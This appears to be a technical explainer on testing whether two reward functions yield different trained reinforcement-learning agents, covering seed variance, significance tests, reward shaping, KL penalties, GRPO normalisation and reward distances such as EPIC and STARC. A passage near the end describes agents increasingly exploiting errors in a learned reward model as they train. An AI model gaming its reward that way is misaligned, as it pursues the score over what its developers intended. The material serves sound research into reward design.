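# Testing whether two reward functions produce different trained agents

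## Reward functions, training runs and what a comparison measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. Researchers often change this rule, for example by adding a bonus for a tidy format, replacing human ratings with an AI's, or giving partial credit. They then compare an agent trained on the new rule with one trained on the old rule, and report that the change helped, hurt or made no difference. Any of these reports can be wrong, because training involves a lot of chance and even two agents trained on the same reward function differ.

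### Agents, policies and rewards

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, if the third reward is 1, it adds 0.81 to the return. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high average return.

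*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and γ is usually 1, so the return is the score of the finished answer.

That score can come from a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs the agent's code against tests, but somebody still has to choose the scoring rule. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small language model to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool. One of their reward functions gives 1 for an answer that matches the reference word for word and 0 for any other answer. Another measures word overlap with the reference,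 using the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Curie", the first function gives 0 and the second gives 2/3.

For politeness or helpfulness no checking program exists, and developers train from preferences instead. People, or another AI, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

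P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. A reward model can be very inaccurate on text unlike its training data, so developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a reference model. The agent then maximises its average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a larger β penalises departures more heavily.

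Many experiments in this field use group-relative training, mainly the GRPO algorithm. The agent writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become 1, −1, 1, −1. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every value is zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt, apart from the effect of any KL penalty. A word-for-word rule therefore gives no signal when every answer in the group is wrong, while a word-overlap rule may still rank the wrong answers.

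### One reward function, many agents

A run is one training from the starting model to a finished agent. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, the seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws behind the agent's actions. A language model usually starts from weights that already exist, but the data order and the sampled answers still vary. *Let's Play Again* (2019), on agents that play Atari games, points out that unlucky starting weights or early actions can lead an agent into a poor solution that it never leaves.

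In an extreme case, Mao and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic and rewarded it by coin flip, so the reward carried no information about which answers were right. The model began at 13.5% accuracy. Of eight runs that differed only in their seed, four finished between 59% and 77.5%. The average over all eight was about 40%, so the other four must have averaged below 20%. Anyone who had trained only one agent would have concluded either that random rewards greatly improve accuracy or that they have almost no effect.

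A reward function together with a training procedure therefore yields a distribution of agents, and each run is one draw from it. Call the runs that use reward A one arm of the experiment and the runs that use reward B the other. The effect under test is

Δ = mean outcome under reward A − mean outcome under reward B,

where each mean covers all the runs that the procedure could produce. Nobody can observe Δ directly. An experimenter estimates it by subtracting the average of the runs in one arm from the average in the other.

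Δ depends on the training procedure and budget. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that scores each intermediate step of a maths solution by generating several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. This reward led a plain right-or-wrong reward by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of training updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points after the same number of generated tokens, because the continuations used 91% of its tokens.

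Δ also depends on which outcome is measured. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares rewards for writing code that differ in how many of the available tests they run. Agents trained with two of these rewards solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems, so Δ for accuracy was close to zero. But their failures split differently between wrong programs and programs that exceeded their resource limits, and the difference was far larger than variation between seeds could explain.

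### Three questions that people run together

Two reward functions can have visibly different formulas and still rank policies identically. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the formula but not the ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) works with classes of reward functions that always have the same optimal policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies.

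Whether two reward functions favour the same best policy is a mathematical question that can sometimes be answered without training anything, but the answer does not settle whether they yield the same agents after a finite amount of training. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that two reward functions can share all their optimal policies and still lead to different distributions of learned ones. Its example is reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing the order of the policies. Shaping often speeds up learning, so after a fixed number of steps the agents differ. The paper leaves open when equal rankings tend to produce similar agents. Longer training does not reliably remove the difference. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning algorithms have no guarantee of reaching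 the best policy outside problems small enough to put in a table, and that they can settle on a worse one without any warning sign.

Two reward functions can agree on what a perfect agent does and still produce different trained agents, as the results of Jayadas and colleagues suggest. A search agent that always gave the reference answer word for word would earn the maximum under both their exact-match reward and their word-overlap reward. A small model cannot do this, and the best policy it can reach may differ between the two rewards. Of the three rewards tested, exact match produced the worst agents at each of three seeds, and they were worst even when scored on exact match. The evidence is not conclusive, because if the three rewards had been interchangeable, there would still have been a one in nine chance of one of them coming last at all three seeds. The experimenters also picked each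 run's best checkpoint on the same questions that they used for the final score.

Nearly identical reward functions can also produce different training updates. Suppose a right-or-wrong reward gives an extra 0.001 points to any answer that ends in a full stop. In a group of four wrong answers, two of them with full stops, the rewards are 0.001, 0, 0.001, 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns these rewards into 1, −1, 1, −1, the same values it would produce if the two answers with full stops were correct.

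### The statistics, on eight runs

Suppose an experimenter trains four agents in each arm and scores each one on held-out questions, meaning questions that played no part in training or in choosing the settings. The percentages of correct answers are:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 58 | 60 | 64 | 66 | 62 |
| Reward B | 55 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 58 |

The estimate of Δ is 4 points. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is how often a gap at least this large would occur if Δ were zero. By convention, researchers declare a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. Here a t-test, the usual test for comparing two means, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the experimenter cannot declare a difference.

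A false positive is a declared difference where none exists. With the 0.05 threshold and a sound test, it happens in one out of twenty comparisons of identical rewards. It can happen much more often when the test is unsound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs with identical settings on a simulated running robot, split into two groups of five. The groups differed in nothing except their seeds, and a test across the whole course of training gave p = 0.0016. (Neighbouring points on a learning curve are hardly independent, which may be part of the reason.)

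Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it is real. If the true Δ were 4 points and the runs in each arm had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, as in the table, this experiment would detect the difference only about one time in three. More runs raise the power. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a tutorial on how the number of seeds affects both kinds of error.

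A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For these eight runs, the interval is −1.5 to 9.5 points. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that a slight loss from reward A fits the data about as well as a gain of nine points.

### Why a thousand questions do not replace a second run

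Two of the agents in the table that were trained with reward A scored 58% and 66%. If each had answered a thousand questions, a test that counts questions and treats the two sets of answers as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0002. The calculation is correct, and the two agents do differ, even though they have the same reward function. If one of them had been labeled "reward B", the same calculation would have looked like strong evidence that the two reward functions produce different agents.

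More questions pin down how good each agent is, which is worth doing. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on this kind of training, recalls a ranking based on 36 test samples that came out in a different order on 500. But questions cannot show how another run would have turned out. *Memory or a Clock?* splits the variation in scores into a part for the seed, a part for the test map, a part for seeds that happen to suit certain maps, and plain evaluation noise. On that model the average over *s* runs, *m* maps and *k* repeats has the variance

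σ²(seed)/s + σ²(map)/m + σ²(seed × map)/(s·m) + σ²(noise)/(s·m·k).

Testing on more maps shrinks every term except the first, which stays at full size when each arm has only one run. Given the run-to-run spread in the table, two agents trained with the same reward would differ by 4 points or more in over a third of cases, even if they were tested on unlimited maps.

Mendi and Bent (2026) found this problem with real agents in *Why2Speak*. They trained a language model to decide when to interrupt a conversation, using either a reward for correct decisions only or one with a bonus for decisions that depend on the model's written reasoning. To measure dependence, they compared how many decisions flipped when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and when they cut off its second half. Three runs on the plain reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with the bonus gave +0.080,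 +0.110 and +0.063. All six figures were statistically significant over test items. Yet comparing only the second run of each arm would suggest that the bonus raised dependence by 0.18, while comparing only the third would suggest that the bonus lowered it. Mendi and Bent conclude that the run is the experimental unit. Mao and colleagues apply the same rule in their statistics and do not count 200 test questions as 200 seeds.

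Variation between training runs matters more in some settings than in others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points that a test of 1,000 items implies. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger models varied by half a point or less. Researchers can't know which case applies until they train more than one agent per arm.

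### Difference, equivalence, undecided

A comparison of two rewards can show a difference, show equivalence, or be undecided. Equivalence means that Δ lies within a margin, which is the largest difference that would still be unimportant and is fixed before anyone sees the data. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish equivalence, which requires a test that can rule out differences larger than the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the eight runs in the table are undecided because their interval contains both zero and differences three times the margin.

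Singh and colleagues established both equivalence and a difference in one study. When they added their step-by-step reward at a low weight, 14 pairs of runs showed it to be equivalent to the plain reward within ±3 points. At a high weight, it lowered the score by 12.4 points, with a confidence interval from 8.7 to 16.1. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an inconclusive result. It compares a reward with and without a bonus for giving the same answer to reworded versions of a problem, using two seeds for each. Changing the seed alone moved the consistency measure by 1.3 to 2.8 points, and the effect of the bonus fell inside that spread. Two runs per version are too few to reliably distinguish a two-point effect from no effect.

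## Working out on paper whether the two rewards can differ

For some pairs of reward functions, algebra shows that the training method would produce the same agent from both, so no training runs are needed. Other pairs look interchangeable but produce different agents. Whether two reward functions are interchangeable depends on the training method. For example, doubling every reward makes no difference under one method and a large difference under another.

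Even if algebra shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, the trained agents can still differ unless the two rewards produce identical updates at every step of training.

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose an agent gets 1 point for reaching the exit of a maze. It may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so a designer may want to reward it for getting closer. A simple bonus for each step towards the exit leaves a loophole, because the agent can step back and forth forever. Potential-based shaping closes the loophole by charging for steps in the wrong direction. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

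R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra terms add this to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ(s₀) is set before the agent's first action, but the agent can influence Φ(s_T) by choosing where to finish. For example, suppose γ = 1 and two possible endings are worth 1 point and 0 points. If their potentials are 0 and 5 respectively, the worse ending now gives the higher total reward.

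Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies if every terminal state has a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2026) give this as the only requirement for episodes of finite length in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HARNESSMDP* that shaping then shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant. In endless episodes with γ below 1, the discounted final potential, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero by itself.

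The potential does not have to be accurate. Müller and Kudenko learn theirs from a small vision-language model that compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. The model's mistakes may make the shaping less helpful, but they do not change which policy is best. To help the agent learn, they also cap the potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, which keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive. The theorem does not require this cap.

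Adding a constant c to every step changes the task whenever episodes vary in length. With γ = 1, an episode of T steps gains cT points. Suppose an agent can finish in 3 steps for 1 point or in 10 steps for 0.8 points. With c = 0.1, the totals become 1.3 and 1.8, so the slow route now scores higher. In endless episodes with γ below 1, every policy gains the same c/(1 − γ), so their ranking doesn't change. Gleave and colleagues show that the constant is then a case of shaping, with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. This argument fails for episodes that end, because the potential is not zero at the end. For a language model, a constant per token rewards longer answers, while a constant per answer doesn't affect the ranking.

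Yi and Song prove that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking its work, can change the agent's best policy, because the agent may check when it doesn't need to.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a fixed environment with endless episodes, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and redistributing an action's reward over its possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, giving a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other is equivalent to giving 0.5 in both.

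Two reward functions can put individual answers in the same order and still rank agents differently. Suppose one scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 10. An agent that always gives the middle answer averages 1 under both. An agent that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time averages 1 under the first reward function but 5 under the second.

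### Training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, average reward minus β times the divergence, gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes

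β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the divergence in the second is zero only if π equals π*.

Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The optimal policy depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the reward for every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward for every answer to another leaves it unchanged. The Bradley-Terry formula also contains only these differences, so preference comparisons between answers to the same prompt never determine the prompt's overall reward level. Two reward models can therefore have very different average scores and the same optimal policy.

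Shaping cancels for the same reason. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, adding shaping to each token of an answer subtracts the prompt's potential from the total reward, which is the same subtraction for every answer to that prompt.

Changing the scale of the rewards changes the best policy, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by one point, and β is 1. The best policy then picks the better answer 73% of the time, and doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. Anyone who compares two reward models at the same β should therefore check the spread of their scores, because a wider spread weakens the effect of the penalty.

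Whether two rewards are interchangeable depends on the kind of policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much a policy reveals about the reward behind it, and analyses optimal policies separately from two kinds of policy that keep some randomness.

### Group-relative training

The normalised reward that GRPO calculates for each answer is called its advantage:

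Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If every reward R becomes aR + b, with a above zero, subtracting the mean removes b. The factor a then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains this proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) reports a numerical check in which four such transformations left the training coefficients unchanged up to rounding.

If a group of four answers gets the rewards (1, 0, 0, 1), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, −1, 1). If wrong answers get −1 instead of 0, the rewards are (1, −1, −1, 1), the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are the same. The penalty therefore has no effect on training, and any improvement a developer reports after adding it must come from chance or from some other change.

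As the full-stop example showed, the same division can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose one of four wrong answers earns a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting, so that the rewards change from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0.01). The mean is then 0.0025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, and the advantages go from zero to about (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). As *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves, no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers. The tidy answer therefore gets the largest advantage possible, and a bonus of 100 points could not raise it further. On hard questions, where most groups fail completely, such a bonus could drive most of the updates. (Formulas for the standard deviation often include a small constant to avoid division by zero. A bonus much smaller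 than that constant would have little effect.)

With only two answers per group, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that only the sign of the difference matters. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as 0.51 and 0.50. A bonus that both answers receive for being different from each other cancels out.

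These results hold only for variants that divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), leaves the division out, so the 0.01 bonus produces advantages of −0.0025 and 0.0075, and doubling every reward doubles every advantage. The choice of variant can also change the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that, for one diversity bonus and groups of four, the policy settles at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695, close to the predicted value in this simple case.

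If a KL penalty stays outside the normalised reward, doubling the rewards no longer weakens the penalty, because the division has already cancelled the doubling.

Many rewards are sums of several parts, and rescaling only one part can change which answer gets the higher total. Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for style, and another scores 0 for accuracy and 0.6 for style. The totals are 1 and 0.6. Doubling the style score makes them 1 and 1.2, which reverses the two advantages. *MO-GRPO* avoids this by normalising each part before adding them up.

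### Distances between reward functions

Most pairs of reward functions are neither equivalent nor completely different, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much they differ. The average difference between their scores is a poor measure. Skalse and colleagues note that if you multiply a reward function by a tiny number, the result is very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite order.

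The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes shaping before it compares anything. It replaces each reward by a canonical version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. Raising the potential of a state changes the raw reward and the averages by amounts that cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical version. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either reward.

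A world with two rooms, X and Y, is small enough to work through by hand. At each step the agent stays or moves to the other room, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The "plain" reward gives 1 for ending a step in Y. The "shaped" reward adds potential-based shaping to the plain reward, with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 2. The "crossing" reward gives 1 only for moving from X to Y.

| Step | Plain | Shaped | Crossing | Canonical plain | Canonical shaped | Canonical crossing |
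|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward for the step from X to Y is 2. Shaped rewards average −1 for steps out of Y, 1 for steps out of X, and 0 across all four steps. The canonical value for the step from X to Y is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

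With all four steps weighted equally, the EPIC distance is 0 between plain and shaped and 0.53 between plain and crossing. The distances computed from the raw columns would be 0.38 and 0.46, which hardly separates the harmless change from the harmful one. The best agent goes to Y and stays there under the plain and shaped rewards, but walks back and forth under the crossing reward.

EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret, the return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The regret is at most

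16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the reward and K measures coverage. K is large when the two best policies often take steps that are rare in the data behind the distance. Even uniform coverage of nine states and four actions allows K to reach 324, which makes 16K more than 5,000. The guarantee is then informative only for extremely small distances.

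The guarantee holds across environments. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, the best policies differ, because one of the rewards makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, which reflects this difference. Training on the grid without slipping would not reveal it.

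STARC, from 2023, is a family of distances between reward functions, each defined for a particular environment. A STARC distance removes shaping and the redistribution of reward over outcomes from both functions, rescales the results to a standard size, and measures the difference between them. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues also use a broader notion of regret. They consider any switch between two policies that increases expected return under the second reward, and ask how much it can reduce expected return under the first. They prove that the largest such loss, as a share of the first reward's full range of expected returns, lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is therefore guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

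This seems to contradict Gleave and colleagues, who argue that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment. Their example is a world where each action leads to a random state, so all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids the problem because it takes the environment into account, and in such a world the rewards count as equivalent. The distance therefore has to be recalculated for every environment.

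Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.778 for EPIC, and 0.782 for DARD, a 2022 method that uses knowledge of which steps can occur. DARD's gain over EPIC was negligible in this test, although *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DARD as more predictive.

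### What the distances assume about coverage

EPIC averages over every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 such combinations. An agent that can only move to neighbouring cells will see fewer than 400 of them.

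One experiment tested the effect of missing data by adding random shaping to a reward function 1,000 times in a world with eight states and calculating the canonical value of a single step each time. All 1,000 values should have been the same, because EPIC is supposed to remove shaping. They were the same with complete data, but their standard deviation rose to 2.84 when a third of the steps were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were missing, which means EPIC was no longer removing all of the shaping.

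Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, adds four averages to the canonical formula. Two use only steps that follow the environment's rules, which are likely to be in the data. The other two include those steps along with others that are often missing. SRRD's values varied less than EPIC's in the same test. Its robustness theorem assumes that both reward samples cover the same steps and that few of the steps that follow the environment's rules are missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues also criticise STARC for the computation it needs, since the versions that best track regret require an estimate of each state's future reward.

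STARC distances are also hard to estimate from samples. The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and larger problems require estimates. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because random errors add up instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with the reversed reward at 1.7, but the estimate of 0.9 would have been badly misleading on its own.

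### Scoring the same outputs with both rewards

For language models, an easier check is to collect several answers to each of a set of held-out prompts, score them all with both reward functions, and compare the scores. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach to control problems in which training an agent is expensive. It compares how two reward functions rank the same trajectories, and calls for a large and diverse set.

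The two rewards should be compared in the way the training method uses them. Pooling all the scores into one correlation can mislead, because differences between prompts can hide differences between answers to the same prompt. "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" (Gleave et al.) proves a version of this for episodes with random starting states, where shaping can move the correlation between returns to almost any value. Subtracting each prompt's average score first avoids the problem. For GRPO, the natural quantity to compare is the advantage, calculated in groups of the size that training will use. This also reveals groups in which one reward gives every answer the same score and the other does not.

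If the check finds different advantages, the two rewards will produce different updates, though the finished agents may still be equally good. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training changes the agent's outputs. In the two-room world, the plain and crossing rewards agree on every step except staying in Y. A sample from an agent that never stays in Y would show perfect agreement, but an agent trained on the plain reward ends up always staying there.

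Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. In a maze with a single target, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false target behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real target. On data from an expert, who never goes near the false target, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005. A reward model learned from preferences had a much larger distance of 0.1 on the same data. But agents trained on the learned model scored −5.6 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

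Data from a mixture of the expert and a random agent exposed the problem, raising Mirage's distance to about 0.4. The equivalent for a language model would be to add answers from trained agents, or to sample many answers and examine the ones that each reward scores highest. This makes missing an important difference between the rewards less likely but cannot rule it out.

### What the algebra leaves open

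In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) tested an order-preserving change on a trading game. A broker takes orders from clients, some of whom know more about future prices than others, and chooses how fast to trade in the open market. Mathematicians have solved this game, so the best trading speed at every moment is known. Wong and Campajola trained agents to play the broker using PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come.

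The shaping used each state's exact value under the best policy as its potential. The final potential is zero, γ is 1 and the starting state is fixed, so the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same constant. It is also about as helpful as shaping can be, because the shaped reward for a step is, on average, zero for the best action and falls with the square of the distance from that action.

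They trained five pairs of agents, using the shaping for only one agent in each pair. Both agents in a pair had the same initial weights, market paths and training settings. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and the agent with shaping did better in three of the five pairs.

This result does not show a difference, because the interval contains zero, but it does not show equivalence either. Agents trained on the original reward in this setting fell about 6 to 7 points short of the best strategy. A loss of 5 points would nearly double that shortfall, and a gain of 8 would more than eliminate it. Declaring the two rewards equivalent from these runs would require an equivalence margin of more than six points, which would mean treating nearly the whole shortfall as unimportant. The theorem does not settle the question, since it concerns the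 ranking of policies and not which of them PPO finds in four million steps. The shaping did change the training signal, raising the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%.

Wong and Campajola also multiplied every reward by 100. This also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the payoff, measured on the original scale, fell by 29.24 points (95% interval 24.54 to 33.93), and it fell for all five seeds. The critic's predictions became much worse, probably because it had to fit numbers a hundred times larger. Removing a small correction term does alter the objective slightly, and it changed the payoff by 1.48 points (interval −7.34 to 10.31). Shaping and rescaling are both harmless according to the algebra, but the training runs showed that rescaling lowered this agent's payoff substantially.

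## Stating which effect is tested and how large a difference matters

Wong and Campajola's trading agent did 29 points worse when they multiplied every reward by 100 and left the learning settings unchanged. A team that adopted the larger rewards would probably adjust those settings, and much of the difference might disappear. Whether the reward matters can therefore depend on whether the team retunes after changing it. It can also depend on when the experimenter compares the agents and on the algorithm, starting model and task.

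### The same settings or the best settings for each reward

For example, when training uses a KL penalty with coefficient β, doubling all rewards changes the optimal policy if β stays the same. But if β is tuned separately for each arm, the arm with doubled rewards can double β too and reach exactly the same optimal policy as before.

Fixed settings suit an engineer who wants to change only the reward in a working system. They usually favour the old reward, because somebody chose them while training with it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) acknowledges a similar bias in its comparison of two training algorithms for language models. Its default settings came from earlier work that had optimised them for PPO, the older algorithm.

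Tuning each arm suits a team that is choosing a reward for long-term use. Both arms should then get the same number of trial configurations, the same number of runs per configuration and the same rule for picking the winner. That rule has to use a common outcome, since the two rewards have different scales. The final comparison needs new seeds, because the winning configuration owes part of its score to luck. If one reward has an extra parameter, such as the weight of a bonus, it has to cover more possibilities with the same budget, which is a real cost of using it. (Unequal tuning can also produce whatever result the experimenter wants, which is one reason to fix the plan in advance.)

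Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Without any bonus, agents succeeded in 99.8% of their last 100 episodes. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, success fell to about 13% at a weight of 0.1, which had not been tuned for this task, but was 100% at a tuned weight of 0.01. Whether the bonus appears to do serious harm or none therefore depends on whether its weight was tuned. Tuning doesn't always help. On a larger version of the grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without the bonus and no more than 0.9% of the time with it at any of the three weights tried.

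The budget should also include the training used to design a reward. In the same study, a language model wrote reward functions for a simulated one-legged robot and revised them after short test runs. After 1,000 episodes of training, the robot reached a return of 525 with the revised reward and 453 with the standard one. With ten runs per arm, that gap could easily be chance. But the test runs had used another 600 episodes, and the standard reward reached a return of 882 when it also got 1,600 episodes. Equalising the episodes did not change the conclusion on the larger key-and-door grid, where agents without shaping rose only to 4.7% and those with the revised rewards reached 97.6%.

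### Equal steps, equal KL or equal score

Comparing agents after the same number of training steps makes sense if training time limits the project. But which reward comes out ahead can depend on the unit used to measure training. Singh and colleagues' step-by-step reward was ahead after equal numbers of updates but far behind after equal numbers of tokens.

Comparing agents after the same number of training steps partly measures how quickly each reward function trains them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit grows as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards given to the starting model's answers, so it is ten times higher when V is a thousand times smaller. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates. Razin and colleagues also prove,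 for a simplified kind of policy, that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train an agent far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the accurate model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score.

Matching on KL distance from the starting model is a way to take speed out of the comparison. It goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then trained agents on the smaller models. As the agents moved away from the starting model, their gold score first rose and then fell, because they increasingly exploited the small models' errors. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

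R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL penalty weight. In these experiments, α was about the same for reward models of all sizes, but β was lower for larger ones, so agents trained on them could move further before the score fell.

Two of these curves are enough to produce opposite answers. Suppose α is 1 for both rewards, β is 0.2 for reward A and 0.4 for reward B, and B moves the agent twice as fast. (The numbers are invented. That d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps is what Gao and colleagues observed without a KL penalty.)

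| Comparison | Reward A | Reward B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps (d = 1.5 for A, 3 for B) | 1.38 | 1.68 | B |
| At equal KL distance (d = 3 for both) | 2.34 | 1.68 | A |
| After 200 steps (d = 3 for A, 6 for B) | 2.34 | 1.70 | A |

A team should choose B if it can run only 100 steps, and A if it wants to know which reward gives better guidance for a given amount of change.

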